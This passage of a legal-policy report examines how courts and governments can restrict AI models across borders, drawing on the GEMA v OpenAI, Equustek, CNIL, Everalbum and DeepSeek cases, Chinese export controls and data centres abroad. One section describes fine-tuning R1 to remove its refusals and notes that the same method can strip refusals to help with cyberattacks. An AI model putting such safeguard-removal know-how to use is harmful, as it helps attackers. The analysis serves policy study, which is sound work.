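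These answers make a licence the most likely outcome, since it would cost far less than retraining or leaving the country. The injunction seems to work mainly as bargaining power for GEMA. Such bargaining power would not help a claimant who wanted a dangerous capability removed and would not sell permission to keep it.

In September 2026 Hogan Lovells still listed the case as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court. GEMA can enforce each prohibition in the meantime if it provides €200,000 as security. OpenAI had wanted the security to reflect its German revenue. Under German law, a claimant who enforces early and then loses on appeal must compensate the other side, so GEMA has good reason to wait.

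### Orders that claim to apply worldwide

The Munich order mostly concerns Germany. Two disputes over Google's search results show what happens when a court or regulator tries to reach beyond its own borders.

Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, sued a distributor, Datalink, for selling a copy of an Equustek product. Datalink left the province and kept selling online in defiance of court orders. Google removed 345 of Datalink's web pages from its Canadian search site, but Datalink moved its goods to new pages, and most of its sales were outside Canada. A judge then ordered Google, which was not a party to the dispute, to remove Datalink's websites from its results everywhere. In *Google v Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that an order limited to Canada would not prevent the harm and that a worldwide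 one would barely inconvenience Google. Google could ask the Canadian courts to change the order if obeying it would break another country's law.

Google went to a federal court in California, where Equustek did not defend the case. Judge Edward Davila ruled that the Canadian order was unenforceable in the United States because Section 230, an American statute, protects online services from liability for what other people publish. Google took this ruling back to British Columbia and asked a judge there to lift the order, but the judge refused in 2018. The American ruling meant that Equustek could not enforce the order in the United States, but it did not forbid Google to obey, and Google wanted to keep its business in Canada.

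*Google v CNIL* (2019) concerned the right of people in the EU to have certain results removed from searches for their names. CNIL, the French data protection authority, had fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove such results worldwide. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU law requires removal only from the search engine's versions for EU countries. Google also had to prevent people in the EU from reaching the results through other versions, or at least seriously discourage them from doing so. The Court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal in a suitable case, after weighing privacy against freedom of information. A French court cancelled the fine the following year.

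### Removing a capability everywhere

Suppose a Californian developer offers one model worldwide, and the model can imitate the voice of a singer who lives in Vancouver. She asks a Canadian judge to order the developer to remove this ability.

*Equustek* would help the singer. A restriction on Canadian users would not protect her, because people in Texas could still make fake songs and sell them to her Canadian fans. The developer would also struggle to name a country whose law requires it to offer imitations of her. Its best argument would be that retraining a model takes months and may make it worse at other things, whereas Google removes pages from its results all the time. A judge who followed *Equustek* closely would therefore be more likely to order a worldwide filter than retraining.

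If the singer lived in Lyon and a court followed *CNIL*, it would start with a narrower order. The developer could comply by refusing such requests from users in the EU and taking reasonable steps against evasion, while people in Texas kept the function. A French court could still decide that her case needed a worldwide order. Because *CNIL* was about privacy law, it would guide but not bind the court on a claim under French law about her voice.

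An order's geographic reach also depends on the remedy. A filter can apply in one country only, as xAI's restrictions on pornography in Britain did, but an order to change the weights affects users everywhere unless the developer maintains a second version or leaves the country. A judge who intends to regulate only France may therefore change the model worldwide by ordering retraining.

American courts might protect this developer less than they protected Google, because Section 230 covers material from someone else and the model generates the fake song itself. The developer might argue instead that the order violates American free-speech rights. Even if it won, the order would still bind it in Canada, as it did Google after 2017, though the developer could ignore it in California.

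### Orders to delete a model

Some orders require a company to destroy a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, obtained one of the best-known in 2021 against Everalbum, the Californian company behind the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition, used faces from their photos to develop technology it sold to businesses, and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts.

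Everalbum settled with the FTC, whose order gave it 90 days to delete any models or algorithms developed wholly or partly from its users' facial data without their express consent to that use. The company then had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a newer model that used none of the data, so the deletion probably did it little harm.

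The FTC relied on a sworn statement because an outsider has no good way to check that every copy of the weights is gone. Copies may sit in backups, on an engineer's laptop, with a cloud host or with a customer. An inspector can confirm that a particular server no longer holds a copy, but has to rely on the company to identify which servers to check. A search for identical files would also miss altered copies, since changing a single number in the weights produces a different file.

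Models developed from the original are harder to find. A company may have compressed the model, fine-tuned it for a customer or merged it with another. An inspector with access to the newer weights might notice that they resemble the original's. If the company trained a new model on the original's answers, the two sets of weights may look unrelated, and the best evidence would be training records that the company keeps. An order can cover all of these models, as Everalbum's broad wording seems to, without giving anyone a way to find them.

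Later orders deal with part of this problem. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required the company to tell third parties to delete images and algorithms as well. That helps if Rite Aid knows who has them and those third parties cooperate, but it does not let the FTC see what is on their computers. A regulator could also demand the host's storage and transfer logs, which the developer cannot easily alter. These might show that a copy went to another data centre, but not that an employee later took one from there.

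In practice, an order to delete a model depends mainly on the threat of perjury charges and the risk that an employee will talk. Both are weaker against a developer abroad, whose staff may never come within reach of an American prosecutor. Anyone can try to use a model, so checking that a company has stopped offering it is much easier than checking that the company has deleted it. An order against public use is therefore more dependable than an order to delete.

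### When penalties affect a foreign developer

Penalties for disobeying a court order differ by country. An English court can fine a company for contempt, seize its assets, and in serious cases imprison responsible directors. German courts impose fines after a breach, and the money goes to the state. Dutch courts usually set a sum in advance for each day of disobedience, payable to the claimant. The penalties in the Grok case reach their cap after 100 days of disobedience, and Offlimits would then have to return to court to seek further penalties.

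Courts can enforce these penalties across borders within the EU. In *Realchemie v Bayer* (2011), the Court of Justice treated a German fine for breaching a patent injunction as a civil matter under EU rules, even though the German state would receive the money. GEMA could therefore have a similar fine enforced in Dublin against OpenAI's Irish company, once the Munich court had set the amount.

The American company is better protected. Most American states have laws for recognising foreign judgments that award money, but these laws exclude fines and penalties, and they don't cover injunctions, which don't award money. GEMA might therefore be able to collect its damages in California but not a fine for breaching the injunction.

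OpenAI can't ignore the Munich order because it has an Irish subsidiary and many German users. A small laboratory could ignore the same order for years if it had no assets or customers in the EU and its directors didn't travel there.

Even a company that obeys an order can often delay until complying no longer harms its business. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025, more than six months before the judgment. The court's first prohibition covers language models generally, so it should also apply to a successor that has memorised the same lyrics, but GEMA would have to test each new model and prove that it had memorised them.

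## DeepSeek in Italy and the problem of published weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had no representative in the EU and apparently no property there when its chatbot became popular in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop serving Italians anyway. The order concerned DeepSeek's own app and website, but DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, its newest model, on 20 January, so anyone with enough hardware could already run it without DeepSeek.

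### The Italian order

On 28 January the authority, known as the Garante, wrote to the two companies that run the service, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence and Beijing DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence. According to Garante privacy's *IA* (2025), it asked what personal data they collected, from where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. Romano's legal commentary adds that it asked what information had been used for training.

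The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from the Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The authority rejected this response a day later in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante privacy, 2025).

The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people inside it. The Garante found that the app was no longer available in Apple's and Google's stores but that the website still worked. People with accounts could log in, and DeepSeek was limiting new registrations only because of what it called large-scale attacks. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was unquestionably offering its service to people in Italy.

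This seems right for a company whose app had been in the Italian stores days earlier. DeepSeek's argument would get stronger the longer the app stayed out of those stores, because under the GDPR's preamble a company isn't targeting Europeans merely because they can open its website.

The Garante found several breaches. DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English and didn't explain the legal basis for each use of data, the company stored the data in China without the required safeguards, and it had appointed no EU representative. The Garante ordered both companies, effective on receipt, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through the DeepSeek service. Disobeying the order is a crime under Italian law and can also bring a GDPR fine. Since a chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, the order amounted to a ban on serving Italy.

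The Garante's order changed less in practice than its announcement that it had blocked DeepSeek suggests. DeepSeek had taken the app down before the Garante issued the order. The Garante addressed the order only to the two Chinese companies, not to Apple, Google or Italian internet providers, so Italians would lose access to the website only if DeepSeek blocked them. DeepSeek could do that, and the Garante had a good claim to authority over the company but very little practical power to compel it.

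DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which investigated whether the company warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can produce false information. The authority closed the case in return for binding commitments, according to The News' *DeepSeek under 'threat', faces growing scrutiny from government regulators* (January 2026). It is odd for a company with no plans to enter the Italian market to make binding promises about how it treats Italian consumers. There appears to be no public report that the Garante has lifted its own order.

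### South Korea and Berlin

DeepSeek gave way in South Korea, acknowledging in mid-February 2025 that it had not taken some of the country's data protection rules into account. The regulator announced that new downloads of the app had stopped, though existing users could keep using it. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had been sending what users typed to a Chinese cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek said it had stopped doing so. Ekonomim's *DeepSeek’in veri gizliliği uygulamaları küresel inceleme altında* reports that the service was fully available again at the end of April.

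The South Korean regulator, like the Garante, could not physically enforce an order in Hangzhou. The most likely explanation for the different result is that DeepSeek wanted to stay in the South Korean market but had told the Italians it didn't want to be in theirs.

Berlin's data protection commissioner tried to get the DeepSeek app removed from Apple's and Google's app stores. In June 2025 she notified both companies that the app was illegal content under the Digital Services Act because it unlawfully sent personal data to China. Both refused to remove it, according to *Apple und Google verweigern DeepSeek-Sperre*, a German news report from 2026. The commissioner now plans to file complaints under the Act, which would make the stores examine the matter again, and then to go to a certified dispute settlement body. Such a body's decisions don't bind the parties, so this may not settle the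 dispute.

The German report raises the possibility that Apple applies a double standard, because it has been quick to remove apps in China when officials there objected. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the Berlin commissioner only sent a notice, which a store must consider but may reject. In Germany the Federal Network Agency is mainly responsible for enforcing the Digital Services Act, and the European Commission has the leading role for stores as large as these. The commissioner therefore has authority over DeepSeek but can't enforce it in practice, and has no power under the Act to give orders to Apple and Google, even though enforcement against them would be easier.

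Governments had less trouble restricting their own staff's use of DeepSeek, because a ministry doesn't need the company's cooperation to take an app off its employees' phones. The News lists bans on official use in Australia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic, among others.

### Why the weights are a separate problem

These measures all concern a service that DeepSeek runs. A state can act against such a service through the app stores, or have internet providers block its website, as Ofcom could seek to do with 4chan. But a company in Milan that downloads R1's weights and runs them on its own machines sends nothing to China, so the Garante's complaint about Chinese storage doesn't apply to it. The order doesn't apply either, since it covers only what the two companies do in the context of the DeepSeek service.

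DeepSeek published R1's weights on Hugging Face, a model repository based in New York. Amazon and Microsoft added the model to their clouds within two weeks. Suppose an Italian insurer also downloaded a copy.

| Where R1 runs or is stored | Who could be ordered to stop | By whom, under whose law | What would continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app and API | DeepSeek | China, under Chinese law; others with little reach | Every copy elsewhere |
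| Repository | Hugging Face | US courts and agencies, under US law; EU authorities for illegal content | Copies already downloaded, other repositories |
| US cloud | Amazon or Microsoft | US courts and agencies, under US law; EU authorities for services offered there | Other clouds and private servers |
| Servers in Milan | The insurer | The Garante and Italian courts, under EU and Italian law | Everyone else's copies |

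An order to Hugging Face would make R1 harder to find, but anyone who already had the weights could upload them elsewhere. After publication, even a government that controlled DeepSeek could not have stopped every copy.

The US government is in the strongest position to act on the two middle steps, although it had no part in making the model. The Commerce Department can prohibit dealings that threaten national security if they involve technology from countries it classes as foreign adversaries. It used this power in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian antivirus program Kaspersky. A similar ban on Chinese models would apply to Hugging Face and the American clouds. Those companies might answer that weights are informational material, much as Legion LegalTech argued about Fable 5. In August 2025 seven Republican senators asked Commerce to examine the security risks of Chinese open models, according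 to The News.

Italy has authority over the insurer whether or not it can do anything about DeepSeek. If the insurer puts customers' records into R1, it is responsible for handling them lawfully, and the Garante can make it stop. The Garante could also object to the weights themselves. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's national authorities, said in December 2024 that a model can contain personal data from its training and that an authority may in some cases order the model's deletion. But the insurer would delete only its own copy, and the Garante would have to find the next company using the model and start again.

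### The altered version of R1

R1 avoids some subjects that are politically sensitive in China. When asked about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, for instance, it tended to refuse to answer or to repeat the government's position. In February 2025 Perplexity, an AI search company in San Francisco, released the weights of a version that answers such questions for anyone to download. It named this version R1 1776, after the year of American independence. To make it, Perplexity had experts identify about 300 censored topics, assembled some 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, and trained R1 further on suitable answers.

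The licence DeepSeek published with R1 allows modification, so Perplexity needed no further permission. It finished its modified version about four weeks after R1's release. That March, Yoon wrote in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* that nothing would stop foreign companies from refining freely available Chinese models.

But R1 1776 changed nothing for people who used the original R1. DeepSeek's app still avoided discussing Tiananmen, and so did the copies on other companies' servers, unless those companies switched to Perplexity's version. DeepSeek faced the same limit when it published an improved R1 that May. It could update its own service immediately, but others running the January model kept it until they chose to replace it. If a court had ordered DeepSeek to remove a dangerous ability from R1, DeepSeek could have complied fully and still left the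 ability in thousands of copies.

Many readers will sympathise with what Perplexity did, but the same method can remove a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack. Whoever does that would almost certainly not become the model's provider under the EU's compute test.

### Whether a few hosts run most copies

Someone hoping to control published models can fairly reply that most people who could download R1 can't run it. To answer at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the memory of the processors, and the memory needed is roughly

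parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8,

where the parameters are the individual numbers in the weights. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which DeepSeek published mostly at 8 bits each, so it takes about 671 GB. A high-end Nvidia H200 processor has 141 GB, and a server with eight of them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. One such server can hold R1. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Woodward and Rogoyski record, and needs 1,400 GB even at 4 bits each, which is more than one of these servers can hold.

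It makes sense for most customers to rent access from a company that already has the machines, so a government might stop most use by acting against a handful of those companies. Chinese developers have also relied on foreign hosts. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, from 2025, explains that these developers were short of chips, and that publishing weights let others with better access to hardware serve the customers they couldn't. If that is still true, everyday use of some Chinese models depends more on American hosts than on anything in China.

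There appear to be no public figures showing how much DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models are used on the companies' own servers, on foreign clouds and on private machines. Download counts don't help much, because one download may serve a million people or never be used. Marketplaces that route requests to competing hosts publish statistics, but only on their own traffic, and a company that runs a model privately, such as a bank, has no reason to report its use.

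People can also run versions of R1 on less hardware than the full-size model needs. Within days of R1's release, a small company called Unsloth published a compressed version that averages 1.58 bits per parameter and takes up about 131 GB, with some loss of quality. DeepSeek released six smaller models trained on R1's answers, the smallest of which runs on an ordinary laptop. These models are much weaker than R1 but good enough for many purposes.

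The bigger difficulty is that the users left after the large hosts complied would include people who run their own copy because they expect a host to refuse them. If ten companies handled 95% of all use and all ten obeyed an order to stop, these people would be among the remaining 5%. Intelligence services and successful ransomware gangs can afford the servers. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. DeepSeek could have closed the hackers' accounts if they were using its API, but nobody could have cut them off remotely if they were running a copy on their own machines.

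Acting against hosts could work well for problems caused by ordinary mass use, such as an assistant giving bad medical advice. It would do much less to stop a few capable people who want to use the model to cause harm.

### China's proposed limits on exporting models

The Chinese government can act before weights leave the country, and in 2026 it began preparing to do so. In July its commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on transfers abroad, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. China has used the catalogue in a dispute before, adding algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American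 business was sold, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

The draft would require a licence to export a large model's core technology, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three tests. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists these as being trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, having at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export. R1 has a third of the 2 trillion parameters, while Kimi K3 has well over that number. Separate entries cover models trained on data that the state classes as important, and would ban the export of models trained on the most sensitive class, "core data".

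What a company must do depends on how the model reaches foreigners. The ministry's explanation appears in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026):

- Foreigners may use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website without an export licence.
- Installing a restricted model on infrastructure abroad is an export. If the Chinese company owns the cloud there, it may qualify for an automatic licence.
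- Publishing weights as open source would also qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry says companies would get more or less on filing.
- The controls would not cover technology that is already public.

This is almost the reverse of the American order against Fable 5, which cut off foreigners' access to a model whose weights never left Anthropic's control. The Chinese approach fits the technology better, because a government can have API access switched off later but has to decide about weights before they are released.

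The catalogue changes were still a draft when the consultation closed on 15 November, but one part has applied since 16 October. Companies must register before they transfer or license the listed technologies abroad, even if the deal was already under way. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) cautions that this registration is not a licence and does not mean a technology is already restricted. The requirement hasn't stopped releases. On 22 October a social media account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another developer, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This account comes from the government, though it matches what the government had promised.

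The draft doesn't affect weights already released, and a stricter version couldn't affect them much either. Beijing could order DeepSeek to delete R1 from its own servers and take it off Hugging Face without affecting the insurer in Milan. It could hold back later versions, security fixes and technical help. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute expects that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud providers for the most capable models, and that he says it is unclear what clearance on filing will mean in practice. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply but isn't doing so now.

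Some companies have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The developer of an open model can change every copy at once only before release, and even then others may be able to train some of the removed ability back in.

Alibaba went further and released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. It may have done so because of the draft rules, to charge for access, or for both reasons. Foreign customers now need Alibaba's continued permission to use the model, and the Chinese government could order Alibaba to cut them off, as Commerce did with Fable 5.

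## Models run on servers in another country

A developer that keeps its weights private, as Alibaba now does with its flagship Qwen model, can still run the model on servers abroad. The country with the servers then gains some power over the model, and how much depends on what the developer lets local companies hold. OpenAI is involved in two projects that divide the work in nearly opposite ways. In Abu Dhabi, an Emirati company provides the site and American companies run the computers. In Germany, a subsidiary of the software company SAP is to run the computers with Microsoft's technology, in the hope of shielding German officials' data and tools from foreign governments' orders.

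### Who controls what at Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a data centre under construction outside Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi* reports that G42, an Emirati AI company, is paying for the project and is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The Emirati government could therefore probably get G42's cooperation without a court order.

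*Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), published on UAE president Mohamed bin Zayed's website, says that G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies the systems. Operating the computers is separate from operating the building, however. Khazna, G42's data-centre company, has more than 230 specialists looking after its sites. Its chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, insists in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that nobody else should be responsible for running them. If the partners follow the usual division between a data centre and its tenants, Khazna will be able to cut the electricity or lock the doors, but only Oracle and OpenAI will be able to log in to the machines.

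OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention weights, but if the site runs models for users, it will hold at least a working copy of the weights. Emirati staff might still be unable to use that copy. In a 2024 post on secure infrastructure, OpenAI proposed encrypting weights so that only authorised processors could decrypt them. If it does this in Abu Dhabi and keeps the keys in America, G42 will hold weights it can't decrypt. OpenAI could also run only its smaller models there. Neither company appears to have said publicly which models the site will hold or who will have the keys.

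The site may not be running any models yet. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. In August, Jasmin said that Khazna had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings, was installing equipment in them and would hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes this first phase as almost finished. There appears to be no public report that OpenAI has started serving users from the site.

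### What the chip licences require

The US government decides how many advanced chips reach the site. In October 2025 it approved exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, while G42 was still negotiating, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. A month later the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for G42. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that the approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department was still discussing with the company. G42 says it will manage the chips under its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system approved under Commerce guidelines. The main worry in Washington has been that Chinese companies might obtain chips or access to them.

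In July 2026 BIS, Commerce's export-control bureau, made it much easier to send advanced chips to the UAE. Its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the UAE government, G42, G42's cloud company Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, receive them without a licence. Anyone else in the UAE still needs one, and an approved company can't buy chips for an end user that isn't approved. Some uses also still require a licence, such as training a Chinese company's AI model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

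G42's and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two haven't become US companies by then, they have to apply to keep it. According to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), specialists in export control had never seen such a clause and didn't know how G42 could satisfy it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake to an American company. G42 said only that it already has substantial ties to the United States and will comply with all applicable requirements. A real change of ownership would let Washington give orders to the owner of the building as well as to its tenants, though the land and the power lines would still be in the UAE.

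Some American analysts think the rule was a bad bargain. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, say it is unclear what the United States got in return. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, in *How Iran Blew Up Trump’s Gulf AI Deals*, write that the administration gave away all of its leverage. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, had already called some of the commentary inaccurate and argued that the change would improve security. The claim that the administration gave away all of its leverage seems too strong while the April deadline stands, because G42 will want newer chips for as long as it is in this business.

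If G42's approval lapsed, the rule would stop new chip deliveries, but it doesn't require chips that have already arrived to be returned or turned off. Switches built into the processors could one day turn them off, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that on-chip controls still lack working prototypes.

The rule covers chips but not models. Model weights are no longer on the export control list, so OpenAI seems to need no licence to send its weights to Abu Dhabi unless the US Commerce Department requires one by letter, as it did for Fable 5.

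### When Washington tells OpenAI to stop

If the US government ordered OpenAI to stop running one of its best models at the site, that would be the easiest of the possible orders to enforce. OpenAI is an American company whose staff, money and investors are mostly in the United States. Its engineers could shut the model down from San Francisco and delete the stored weights or withdraw the keys. The US government could also turn to Oracle.

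The effect on Emirati users would depend on the order's wording. An order covering only the site would leave OpenAI free to answer them from servers in another country, perhaps a little more slowly, but one that covered Emirati users would cut them off wherever the servers were.

The UAE would still have a working data centre if G42 or somebody else in the country could take over the machines. G42 could load an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 and have a weaker service running fairly soon. The remaining limits on use don't obviously prevent this, because serving a published Chinese model to Emirati ministries isn't the same as training a model for a Chinese company. The security requirements attached to G42's first 35,000 chips might prevent it, however, and G42 might also decide against it because it would be asking Commerce for more chips the following April.

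### When Abu Dhabi tells the operator to stop

The UAE can stop the model at this site without OpenAI's cooperation by having Khazna or the electricity supplier cut the power. It could also order Oracle's and OpenAI's local staff to stop work, though going through Khazna would be quicker.

OpenAI's model would keep running everywhere else. OpenAI expects the site to be able to serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. Those users would probably notice slower answers or tighter usage limits while the company shifted the load to other data centres. To also stop people inside the UAE from using the model, the government would have to get internet providers to block it, as it has long done with calls on apps such as WhatsApp.

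The Emirati government could also threaten to turn off the power unless OpenAI added a filter for Emirati users. Carrying out the threat would hurt Emirati interests, since G42 paid for the building and the UAE wants other foreign companies to put their machines in the country.

Iran has shown that a government can also stop a data centre it has no authority over. Its attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April its armed forces published a video naming Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report, based on six unnamed people, that planners now want a network of smaller, better protected sites instead of one enormous campus. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. Spreading the computers out would protect them from missiles but wouldn't change who can legally stop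 them, because the Emirati government would have authority over every site.

### When the two governments disagree

The hardest case would arise if the US government ordered OpenAI to stop running the model in Abu Dhabi and the UAE ordered the company to keep running it, perhaps because hospitals and ministries there relied on it.

Under the 1987 *Restatement*, a state may generally require a foreign company to do something on the state's own territory even if the company's home state forbids it, but generally may not require the company to do something in another country that is illegal there. On this view, the UAE could tell OpenAI's staff in Abu Dhabi to keep the machines running, but it couldn't tell engineers in San Francisco to send a decryption key. Washington, in turn, generally shouldn't forbid a company to do in Abu Dhabi what Emirati law requires there.

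American governments have not always accepted that restraint in export control. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe and applied its export ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. France ordered one of them, Dresser France, to deliver compressors it had already built. Dresser France shipped them, and the administration immediately cut it off from American goods and technology. A Dutch court ordered another American-owned subsidiary to honour its contract despite the ban. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November after months of protest from allied governments.

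Dresser France could obey the French order because the compressors were in France. Obeying a similar order from the UAE would require someone in Abu Dhabi to have the weights in a usable form.

If the processors need a key from OpenAI each time they load the model, OpenAI can stop the model by withholding keys, though it may keep running until the machines have to be restarted. Ordering G42 to keep the model running would not prevent this. If G42 can access an unencrypted copy, it could run the model without OpenAI's help, provided it also had the serving software and people who understood it. The UAE would then have an independent copy, which would gradually fall behind the versions available elsewhere.

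OpenAI would almost certainly obey Washington, because it has far more to lose in the United States than in the UAE, and breaking American export law can be a crime. The UAE could seize whatever OpenAI owned at the site, but that would not get it the key.

The Emirati government might well prefer to lose one AI model and negotiate rather than run a copy against Washington's wishes, because it has so much at stake. The US Commerce Department could let G42's approval expire or blacklist the company. The countries' relationship also includes American security commitments, the future of US military bases and a promised $1.4 trillion of Emirati investment, according to EnterpriseAM.

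### A German operator for American software

The UAE accepted that American companies would run its flagship project. Some European governments have tried to avoid this by using what they call a sovereign cloud, a cloud service that a foreign government should not be able to cut off or read data from. In one common version, a local company employs the staff and runs an American supplier's software in local data centres, separately from the supplier's worldwide network. Bleu, a company set up by Orange and Capgemini, does this in France with Microsoft's software, and Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of SAP, does it in Germany.

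In September 2025 SAP and OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public employees that would run on Delos Cloud. They planned to launch it in 2026, and SAP said it would expand Delos's capacity in Germany to 4,000 AI processors. The service would use OpenAI's model, Microsoft's cloud software and machines run by Delos.

Microsoft can close an ordinary cloud customer's account from its headquarters near Seattle. It would have no such account to close for the German clerk, because Delos's own staff run its servers and accounts. Delos still depends on its suppliers in other ways.

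| What Delos gets from a supplier | What happens if it stops | How soon it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates from Microsoft | Security flaws stay open | Weeks or months |
| Expert support | Faults take longer to repair | At the first serious fault |
| Licences for the software and the model | Delos may lose the right to use them | At once or never, depending on the contract |
| Keys to OpenAI's weights, if OpenAI keeps them | Delos can't load the model again | At the next restart, or sooner |
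| New models from OpenAI | The service becomes outdated | Perhaps a year |

Even if updates continue, they carry a risk, because whoever writes an update can change what the software does. Delos can test an update before installing it, but nobody can fully check millions of lines of code. Refusing updates for long is dangerous too, since attackers look for systems with known flaws.

The companies' announcement didn't explain who would hold the keys to the weights, a point on which OpenAI's and Germany's interests conflict. OpenAI wants to keep its weights from being stolen, which is best done by making sure the host can't open them, but Germany wants the service to survive an American order, which requires a host that can. Even if Delos met every requirement about German staff and German soil, an American order to OpenAI could still end the service.

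Woodward and Rogoyski think smaller states can realistically control how a model runs and the data it handles. OpenAI for Germany would give Germany control over the data and the machines, but Germany and OpenAI would share control over how the model runs, and the US government can give OpenAI orders.

The United States also has more leverage over SAP than Delos's location in Germany suggests. SAP earns a large part of its revenue there, and in 2021 it admitted illegally exporting software to Iran and paid more than $8 million to settle the matter with American authorities. If Commerce told OpenAI to withdraw its model from foreigners and also warned SAP to stop using it, SAP's lawyers might tell Delos to comply even though Delos's engineers could keep the model running.

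### What the CLOUD Act can and can't compel

The CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018, lets American authorities obtain data but gives them no power to shut anything down. People who worry about American control of European clouds often bring it up.

The law grew out of a warrant that American investigators served on Microsoft in 2013 for a customer's emails, which were stored in a data centre in Dublin. Microsoft refused and won in a federal appeals court. Congress passed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court. It requires a provider under American jurisdiction to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" even if the data is abroad. Investigators still need a warrant or another proper legal demand. To stop a company from running a model in Germany, the government would have to rely on a different law, most likely on export control or sanctions.

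"Possession" and "custody" are fairly clear, but American courts disagree about "control". Some ask whether a company has a legal right to get the data on request. Others, including the federal courts in New York, ask whether the company could get the data in practice. The appeals court in San Francisco applied the first, stricter test in a 1999 case about price-fixing in the citric acid trade. It refused to make an American accounting firm produce documents held by the Swiss member of its international network, because the American firm had no legal right to demand them.

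Under the stricter test, Microsoft probably doesn't control a German ministry's files on Delos's servers, since Delos isn't its subsidiary and doesn't have to give it access to them. The answer is less certain under the practical test, because someone might argue that Microsoft could write an update that copied the files and sent them to Seattle. Counting that as control would be a large step for a court, since nearly every software company could do the same to its customers. A more ordinary risk comes from SAP, Delos's parent company. A parent usually has control over its subsidiary's records, so an American court with jurisdiction over SAP might order it to get the files from Delos. EU privacy law restricts such transfers, so SAP would then face conflicting legal obligations too.

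Microsoft's ordinary European data centres are much more exposed, because the company runs them itself. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never hand French public-sector data to American authorities without French consent. He added that this had never happened.

A service can keep its users' data safe from disclosure and still be easy to halt. If OpenAI holds the key to the weights but never sees what German officials type, it has nothing to disclose about them, but it can stop the model. Conversely, if a ministry runs an open-weight model on its own machines but has Microsoft store backups of its chats, American investigators might obtain the backups but could not halt or modify the model.

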